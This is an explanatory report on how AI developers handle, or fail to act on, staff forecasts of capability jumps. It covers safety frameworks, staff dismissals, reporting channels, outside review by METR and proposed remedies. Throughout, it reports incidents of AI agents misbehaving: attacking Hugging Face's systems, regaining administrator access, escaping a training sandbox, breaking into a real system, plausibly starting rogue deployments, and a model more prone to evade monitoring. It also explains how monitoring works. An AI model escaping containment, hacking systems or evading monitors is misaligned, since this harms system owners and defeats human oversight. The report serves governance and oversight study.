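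In the August announcement, OpenAI compared its response to what it did in June 2025, when it described its preparations for models approaching the High threshold in biology. The comparison is generous to OpenAI, because in 2025 it warned the public before it had a model it treated as High, while it spoke about Astra only after tests suggested that the model might already be Critical. The December post is a closer match for the biology warning, but it concerned the lower threshold, High.

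The one early sign about models related to Astra came on July 19, when an internal model from the same family regained administrator access in the research environment. It used material that earlier agents had left behind, so this was weak evidence of its own hacking skill. OpenAI stressed that the model differed from Astra in the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behavior. The company has not said whether the episode influenced its August tests.

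The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, as it did for Critical self-improvement. The 2025 version gave examples of safeguards for High models, such as monitoring, restricted access and training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it had no equivalent list for Critical models. It also did not specify how strong isolation had to be, how much monitoring was enough or what evidence of alignment OpenAI would need.

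OpenAI responded with a series of partial pauses, some of which it had begun because of the Hugging Face incident:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | Resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | After the incident | Resumed after two weeks |
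| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold by August 18 | Restarted on August 28 |
| Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | August 7 | Many workloads were still paused on August 18 |

OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. Some training and testing continued where the new controls were in place, and the company moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. OpenAI's own practice was to treat a model as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. It could still argue that the instruction to halt did not yet strictly apply in August, because it had only failed to rule out Critical. It could also argue that its stricter controls specified the missing safeguards, but then it was writing the standard while already working on the model that needed it.

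Even so, OpenAI reported that the pauses substantially delayed frontier research, and it estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In early August, before the Astra announcement, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said at a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security," according to Axios. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

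It is harder to say how much of this was a response to what OpenAI expected from future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed it was not simply reacting to the breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described "an incredible feeling of urgency," partly because other developers would soon have similar models. In its own statement that day, OpenAI cited "rapid progress in our internal research" alongside the incident and the evidence about Astra. This suggests expectations had some influence, but the company gave no forecast that outsiders could compare with later results.

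OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It had held back some of its larger runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for the training environment. It had some evidence that its new approach was working. In a test modeled on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts when production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, but the framework still contained no standard for Critical models.

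## Why do staff who expect trouble stay silent or go unheard?

One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in May 2026, but in early July the leaders handling security incidents still did not know about it. OpenAI has not explained why. Accounts from current and former staff of AI developers suggest four obstacles to such a warning: secrecy, a fixed launch date, fear, and the weak position of the team giving it. The evidence is uneven, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

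### Secrecy

In April 2025, a former OpenAI employee complained that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" even inside the company. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, this person could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept its promises, or who was working on them.

The anonymous employee complained that safety work was hidden, not that research was hidden from safety staff. But when safety work is hidden, a researcher who expects a capability jump may not know whom to tell. Obsolete noted that the version of OpenAI's framework published that month did not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Staff may have been able to look up the names internally, and one employee may not be typical.

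There is less direct evidence that developers keep research from their safety staff. OpenAI's olympiad result surprised many of its own researchers, but nobody has said whether the safety teams were among them. In October 2024, Anthropic described security controls it was planning or strengthening, including several levels of clearance and separate permissions for each role, covering "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run). Anthropic had good reason to protect these from theft, but they are also among the best evidence for forecasting capabilities. The controls need not affect forecasts if the evaluators have clearance, but Anthropic did not specify who has it.

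A more recent example is ambiguous. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote that Korbak had worked to find the root cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. Monitorability is how well people or software can follow what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Korbak may have had to look for the cause after the drop appeared because nobody had told the safety staff enough about the design in advance. But a researcher who knows every detail of a design may still need experiments to find out which detail caused a change.

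### Schedule

Staff can speak freely and still be too late. Before a company sets a launch date, taking a warning seriously may require only some extra planning, but afterwards somebody has to argue for a delay.

A representative of the preparedness team told the Washington Post that the team's reaction to the rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024 was "Let's not do it again," according to the Sun Journal. A year later, testers were complaining about even shorter deadlines.

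Competitors can bring a release date forward. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model, Altman said he would move up some of OpenAI's releases (Fortune, 2025). It is not known whether these included the models with the shortest tests. But in July 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was postponing a model with downloadable weights because it needed time for more safety tests. The case for waiting was unusually strong because OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model after release.

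The schedule also affects who can object. OpenAI launched deep research weeks before it published the tool's system card, which contained its February 2025 warning about biological threats. The company may well have finished the tests before the launch, but anyone who relied on the published card, including outside experts, could not question the company's judgment until people were already using the product.

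### Fear

Management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees can come to share the belief that speaking up about problems is useless or dangerous. They attributed this "climate of silence" partly to managers who dislike negative feedback and assume that they know best. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements.

In 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a complainer or troublemaker. About a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference. The study did not measure how often people stayed silent, so it does not show what share of concerns go unspoken, and none of the interviewees were forecasting AI capabilities.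 Still, the finding suggests that a company can miss warnings even if it threatens no one. Someone who expects a capability jump but cannot yet prove it has particular reason to worry about looking foolish.

The first large public dispute about fear of speaking out at OpenAI concerned departing staff. In May 2024, it emerged that the company had asked them to sign agreements not to criticize it, and had tied the agreements to their shares. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* explained that employees who spoke out could lose valuable equity. Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

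In June, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and six of the 13 withheld their names. The group wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues."

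The agreements left employees free to warn their own managers, so they do more to explain why the public heard little than why leaders heard little. Platformer also objected that the letter's signatories offered few details. The agreements may be why, which makes the letter hard to evaluate.

A dismissal that spring bears more directly on forecasts. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later told the Dwarkesh Patel Podcast that he had angered the company with a memo about weak security. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers for comment, and that when he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

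If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI treated a capability forecast as a secret, and colleagues could have concluded that putting a date in writing was risky. But the document had gone outside the company, so the episode does not show that OpenAI discouraged forecasts internally. thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

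### The dismissals of 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, set out what each of them said about the reasons:

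| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the investigation | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of the program on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked |
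| Mikita Balesni | Alignment tests, and commitments between companies to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Balesni shared no company secrets and kept managers informed |

In their joint letter, the three also denied leaking information to the news site The Information about designs that are harder to monitor. They argued that the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

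OpenAI says an investigation found repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside safety auditors inside the company.

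Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three researchers had broken or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. An employer may have legal reasons to keep such details private, and the researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as normal, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

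The dispute may make colleagues more guarded, whoever is right. The three wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If so, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and their safest course is to say less to everyone.

But the letter is poor evidence that fear suppressed the early signs that summer. According to the letter, employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until the week of the dismissals, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. NPR put the number of signers across the leading companies at more than a thousand. Those employees were not afraid to take a public position, though joining hundreds of colleagues is much safer than contradicting a manager alone about a particular model. None of the three researchers claims that OpenAI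 punished them for a capability forecast.

### Standing

A team can also speak up but lack the influence to change anything. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left before GPT-4o was tested, so his criticism extends beyond that launch.

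Computing power is a more concrete measure of a team's influence. About six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune that the company had never given the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). A team without the computing power it was promised has trouble running the experiments it needs to find evidence for its suspicions.

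The preparedness team's representative, however, told the Post in 2024 that the team had the full support of top executives. The two accounts concern different teams, so they may both be right. The preparedness team's leaders did not stay in the role long. OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that, at one point, Mądry was the only person there in a safety role "who was empowered at all." The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in about March 2025. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026, and he moved to other work about five months later.

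Nobody is publicly known to have held the title during the roughly ten months between Candela and Scandinaro. OpenAI had spread the work over several teams and given the Safety Advisory Group responsibility for governance, so the tests continued. Such changes probably harm forecasts more than tests, because a warning about a model two years away is easily forgotten if the person who received it has moved on.

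After the disputed reorganization of July 2026, OpenAI told The Next Web that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The article gives a good argument for this arrangement. Colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central team and forgetting them, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers hear about problems sooner, which would remove a handoff. But an expectation about general ability, like the one Anthropic's staff had about Mythos Preview, is not within any one specialist's area, so Jain would probably have to be the one to notice it.

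Whether a warning is heard also depends on how much proof leaders demand. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized a company blog post that presented its caution over GPT-2, a 2019 model, as a product of outdated assumptions. Brundage thought the post implied that "concerns are alarmist" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's position was that it learns more by releasing models gradually and watching how people use them. That approach works best when each model is only slightly different from the last. Staff who forecast a capability jump expect the next model to be very different, and they can't have overwhelming evidence of that before the model exists. However, Brundage's criticism was of the post and did not describe a decision in which OpenAI had applied such a standard.

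### Channels for raising concerns

When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets employees raise concerns about a possible breach or how the company is carrying out the framework.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation, and it posted the update in March. According to Anthropic, the revision added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The informal route is an improvement for anyone who is worried but unsure whether a rule applies, because asking a question is less risky than making an accusation.

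Even so, a manager who ignores a researcher's prediction has probably not violated Anthropic's current scaling policy. OpenAI's wording is somewhat broader, and an employee could use it to complain that the company is carrying out its framework badly. But a hotline is poorly suited to reporting that a training run is going unusually well.

There appears to be no public count of how often staff use these channels, or of what happens to their reports. The closest is a list Anthropic published in October 2024, which gives four cases in which it had not fully followed its first policy. In one, it completed evaluations three days late. In another, some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic attributed the list to its own review and did not mention employee reports.

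In 2024, Senator Schatz's office published a letter asking OpenAI to describe its reporting channels and who they report to. More than two years later, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

Informal contact may work better than any of these. An OpenAI director learned about the GPT-4 test in India from an employee in a hallway. According to the joint letter, Balesni had been discussing monitorability with board members and senior executives. But such contact depends on personal access, and Balesni's dismissal may make others more reluctant to use theirs, even if OpenAI had other reasons for the dismissal.

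### Who is speaking

People who leave a company over safety tend to be more worried or frustrated than the colleagues who stay, and journalists seek them out, so their accounts are not representative of the staff as a whole. If one employee in fifty had a bad experience at a company of 2,000 people, 40 people could give damning interviews. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. That would be harder to dismiss than a few dozen interviews, but Kokotajlo is a critic too, and his estimate does not show why each person left. Those who stay are also biased, since their pay and shares depend on the company.

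Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic has largely escaped public criticism from former staff. This may be because its employees get a better hearing, trust the company more, or have been there for less time. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in early 2026 with a farewell letter that Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called "painfully devoid of specifics". Even less is known about other developers, and their staff's silence is not evidence that warnings get through.

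Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so the common objection that employees exaggerate the power of their company's models for financial gain does not apply to him. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that a race would force it to cut corners. He had worked there for only four months.

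### Leaders who already knew

Coxon's account supports a different explanation, that leaders heard the concern but judged competition more important. He wrote that executives moderate their language in public but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, agreed and added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both. Marks was giving an impression, not a survey result, but it contradicts the idea that junior staff are worried while executives are unaware.

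Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expressed concern in public that month. He said that if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong," according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Coxon said work continues anyway because researchers believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

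A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 made a harsher charge against OpenAI. Its central allegation, as Tech Brew summarized it, was that Altman repeatedly chose to give less priority to safety commitments he had championed in public. The magazine drew on memos by Sutskever, who had passed on at least one claim about Altman without checking it, and on notes by Amodei, who now runs a competing company. Both men knew OpenAI's leadership first-hand and had fallen out with it.

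Executives who fear AI in general may still not know what a particular model will be able to do. An executive can believe that AI might kill everyone within a decade and have no idea that the model now in training will be able to break into another company's servers. The warning the White House received about bin Laden in August 2001 was similarly general.

Astra's monitorability is a better test because the concern was specific. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called the ability to monitor models' reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction," according to Korbak and colleagues, so the company's leaders already knew about the problem. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had deployed Astra after acknowledging that it would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring. The leaders may have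 decided that other safeguards made up for this, since OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. But the decision fits a concern that was known and overruled much better than one that was never passed on, and Balesni proposed an agreement between companies rather than a better reporting channel.

But a specific warning can make a difference even to leaders who already have general fears. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra in August once it had specific evidence about the model's hacking skills, although its leaders had been aware of the competition all along.

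The two explanations can also reinforce each other. About a quarter of the people in the 2003 interviews had stayed silent because they thought speaking would change nothing. An engineer who believes the executives know the danger and have chosen to continue has the same reason not to mention that the next model looks unusually strong, even though the executives may not know.

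## What would make a forecast count in a decision?

Companies, researchers and legislators have suggested several ways to give forecasts more weight, and some are already in use. None addresses all four explanations for why an anticipated capability jump might not affect a decision.

| Remedy | Explanations it addresses | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Written forecasts, scored afterwards | Not foreseen; not passed on | Tried in other industries; proposed for AI developers |
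| Triggers based on lead time | No rule for acting on it | Proposed |
| Escalation rules with power to stop work | Not passed on; no rule for acting on it | Partly in place at OpenAI since July 2026 |
| Internal audit | Not passed on | Common in other industries; proposed for AI developers |
| Outside review | Not passed on; known and overruled | Tried at four companies |
| Law | Not passed on; known and overruled | In force in California since January 2026 |
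| Shared limits on capability | Known and overruled | Proposed in November 2026 |

### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

Before Heron's main training run, the developer could ask the run's designers to write down the loss they expect, the scores they expect on tests of dangerous skills, and the probability that Heron will cross each threshold. Someone outside the training team would send these forecasts to the people who decide on safeguards, and score the forecasts once the results were in.

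A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Heron crosses the threshold for hacking, an engineer who gave this an 80% chance scores 0.04, and a manager who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by always answering 50%.

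Scoring forecasts would give leaders a reason to listen to a junior engineer with a good record. After a failure, investigators could also use the dated forecasts to check whether anyone had predicted the jump and who had received the prediction.

The best evidence from other industries comes from markets in which employees bet on their own company's results. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed firm. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' experts, which makes the typical error about 13% smaller. Google's employees were too optimistic about their company, though the markets' biases generally shrank over time. An earlier study of Google's markets, by Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers, found that people who sat close together made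 similar trades. Information apparently spreads more easily between neighboring desks than across a company, and a market or a shared file of forecasts can help spread it more widely. But better accuracy doesn't show that managers changed their plans.

A developer trains only a few frontier models a year, so it has fewer chances to check its forecasts than Ford, whose employees could forecast sales every week. Suppose a forecaster's ranges are meant to contain the true result 80% of the time but contain it only half the time. Over five runs, the forecaster still has a 19% chance of being right at least four times and so looking well calibrated. Over 20 independent questions, the chance of being right at least 16 times is only 0.6%. Asking several questions about each run would help, but less than these figures suggest, because one unexpected jump could make many of the answers wrong together.

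Researchers can also backtest forecasting methods, using older data to predict results that are already known. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods this way. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from computing power or release date, while others first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a score. Backtesting can show which formula to start from, but not whether an engineer's inside knowledge would improve on it.

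Company lawyers may dislike written forecasts. A forecast that Heron would probably cross a threshold would look bad in court if the company went ahead and people were hurt. Staff who knew this might give lower probabilities than they believed. Scoring discourages that only if they care more about their scores than about a lawsuit.

### Working backwards from the date

A lead-time trigger is a rule that starts work on a safeguard early enough to finish before a model is likely to need it. Suppose the safeguards take six months to build, and forecasters expect Heron to cross the hacking threshold in nine months, give or take three. If the developer waits three months to start, there is an even chance that the safeguards will be late, because Heron is as likely to cross before the expected date as after it.

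If "give or take three" means a standard deviation of three months on a bell curve, there is a 5% chance that Heron crosses the threshold within about four months:

9 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 4.1

If a forecast gives a 5% chance that a capability will arrive within four months, a developer that tolerates only a 5% risk of being late must have the safeguards ready by then. Since they take six months to build, the developer should have started two months ago.

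| When work on the safeguards starts | Chance that Heron crosses the threshold first |
|---|---|
| Two months ago | 5% |
| Today | 16% |
| In three months | 50% |
| When a test confirms the crossing | 100% |

A more precise forecast can save as much time as faster engineering. If the standard deviation were a month and a half instead of three months, the 5% point would move from 4.1 months to 6.5, and the developer could start today with two weeks to spare. But if the forecast's standard deviation is still three months, the six-month building time has a standard deviation of two, and the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is about 3.6 months (√(3² + 2²)), and the developer should have started almost three months ago.

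These calculations assume that progress continues at roughly the expected pace. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. At that faster pace, nine months of expected progress takes less than five months. The bell curve in the example gives an arrival that early only about an 8% chance.

The rule is also easy to manipulate. A manager who wants to postpone the work can report an uncertainty of one month instead of three, which moves the start date from two months ago to more than a month from now. Scoring past forecasts would help expose this. The 5% is also a choice, and it should depend on how the harm from being late compares with the drawbacks of starting too early. Starting early often wastes little, because a developer that keeps training stronger models will eventually need the safeguard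 anyway.

OpenAI's 2023 framework came close to such a rule by setting a deadline based on a forecast, but it did not specify a probability. The current frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent.

### Someone who can stop a run

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules address two decisions from that summer: the on-call advice to let a test continue and the quick restart in July.

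OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run should stop within about an hour. On July 19, staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert.

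The instruction to pause by default may matter more than the speed. Under the new rule, an alert like the one on June 27 should lead to a pause if it is at the highest level, because the responders knew what the agents were doing and could not have called the alert false.

Staff had stopped models before these rules existed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a limited internal trial of a model trained to work for long periods. When the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed, the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It published this account on July 20, the same day its responders linked the company's own agents to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could therefore act on an early sign when people were watching a model closely and had the authority to withdraw it.

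In September, after OpenAI had announced the new rules, an agent escaped a training sandbox. The company says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause suggests OpenAI had become quicker to stop work, but the escape was another containment failure.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because responders with half an hour to decide may get used to dismissing alerts. OpenAI hopes to eventually automate shutdowns for severe problems. Tired staff would then no longer have to make that decision, but automatic shutdowns could also interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

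None of this helps with a forecast, because a monitor can detect only what a model is already doing. A similar rule for forecasts might require a named executive to reply in writing within two weeks to any researcher who predicts that a planned model will cross a threshold. OpenAI has not announced such a rule.

### Internal auditors

Many large companies have an internal audit department, which checks whether other departments' controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that AI developers should have one too. He had earlier applied the three lines of defense model to AI companies. In this model, researchers and product teams are the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line and advise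 and challenge the first. Internal auditors are the third line and check the other two.

Schuett argued that auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. At OpenAI in 2023, an auditor could have asked the general counsel about GPT-4 Turbo before Murati's complaint reached the independent directors second-hand. For a capability jump, an auditor could interview the training team after each run, read its messages from the planning stage, and compare what the team expected with what decision-makers were told.

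But audits usually take place on a schedule and after the event. At OpenAI, an audit would have caught the agents' message board in time only if it had fallen in the six weeks between late May and the breach. Auditors also check a company against its own rules, so they have little to check if no rule requires a forecast. They may lack the technical knowledge to recognize an important forecast, and executives can still influence them through budgets and promotions. Large banks had internal auditors before the financial crisis of 2008, and many of those banks still took risks that their boards did not understand.

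The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to make somebody responsible for this kind of assurance. There is no public evidence yet that an internal auditor at an AI developer has traced a forecast.

### Outside reviewers

METR has tested outside review more thoroughly than anyone else. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected the problem to become more serious within months.

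METR sent all four companies a draft of the report, including that forecast, a week before publication. The Hugging Face breach in July resembled the forecast only loosely, since the agents came from a test that staff had started, but it was a step in the direction METR had predicted. OpenAI has not said whether anyone there changed a plan because of the report.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities may become false as soon as capabilities jump. Anthropic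 had listed sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its own argument.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review 113 days after the date the Risk Report applied to, too late to influence the first decisions about those models.

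The companies set different terms for each review:

| Review | What METR could use | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information | Withdraw without anyone knowing, or redact its own information |
| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts | Set the period, July 7 to 13 |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto or redact the review; it did neither |
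| Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |

Companies could withdraw silently from the May study, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

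METR and Redwood Research could study why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why the early signs had not led OpenAI to stop them, because their review period began only on July 7. OpenAI investigated that second question itself, with outside advisors and oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee.

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that since October six METR staff have been able to use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact the analysis. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research, explaining that this evidence could help competitors. That concern is reasonable for new training methods. The redactions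 make METR's conclusions harder for the public to check, but Anthropic's leaders can still use the full findings in their decisions.

Preparing for an outside review can be useful in itself. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models entered real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that this set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into somebody's system in January. Nobody at Anthropic had known about it until then. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

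### California's law

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their published frameworks must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

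These duties apply even to models the public has never seen. Under a quarterly schedule, a state official could learn that staff were using an unusually strong model before the company announced it. But the summary covers risks the company has assessed, and the law does not require the company to estimate what its next model will be able to do.

The law's whistleblower protections also leave a gap. They forbid retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. But the protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes Heron's evaluators, but not the training engineer who first expects the jump. California's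 general whistleblower law protects that engineer only when reporting a suspected legal violation, which does not include an unusually good training run.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This guarantees a route to the board, which many warnings lacked. But a quarterly report could reach the board after the developer has already given a new model to its staff.

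The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that spends billions of dollars on training could easily afford this, so bad publicity may deter it more. The state has not publicly enforced the law over the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the reports the office has received from covered employees, which should give outsiders a first idea of how many there are.

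### A shared limit

Shared limits are meant to solve the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its policy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026, AI leaders were coming to agree that progress might soon have to slow.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

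According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on the logarithmic scale, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expected "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7. This capability forecast has a measurable trigger, but "transformative" is too vague to score.

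This measure would help forecasts count because loss is what developers predict best, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4. If a training engineer forecast from small runs that Heron would finish at a loss of 0.69, and the agreed limit was 0.70, the developer would know before starting that it had to prove its safeguards first.

But loss can miss a large jump in capability. Replying on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not measure what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. At the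 pace Anthropic once measured for its own models, that gap is more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

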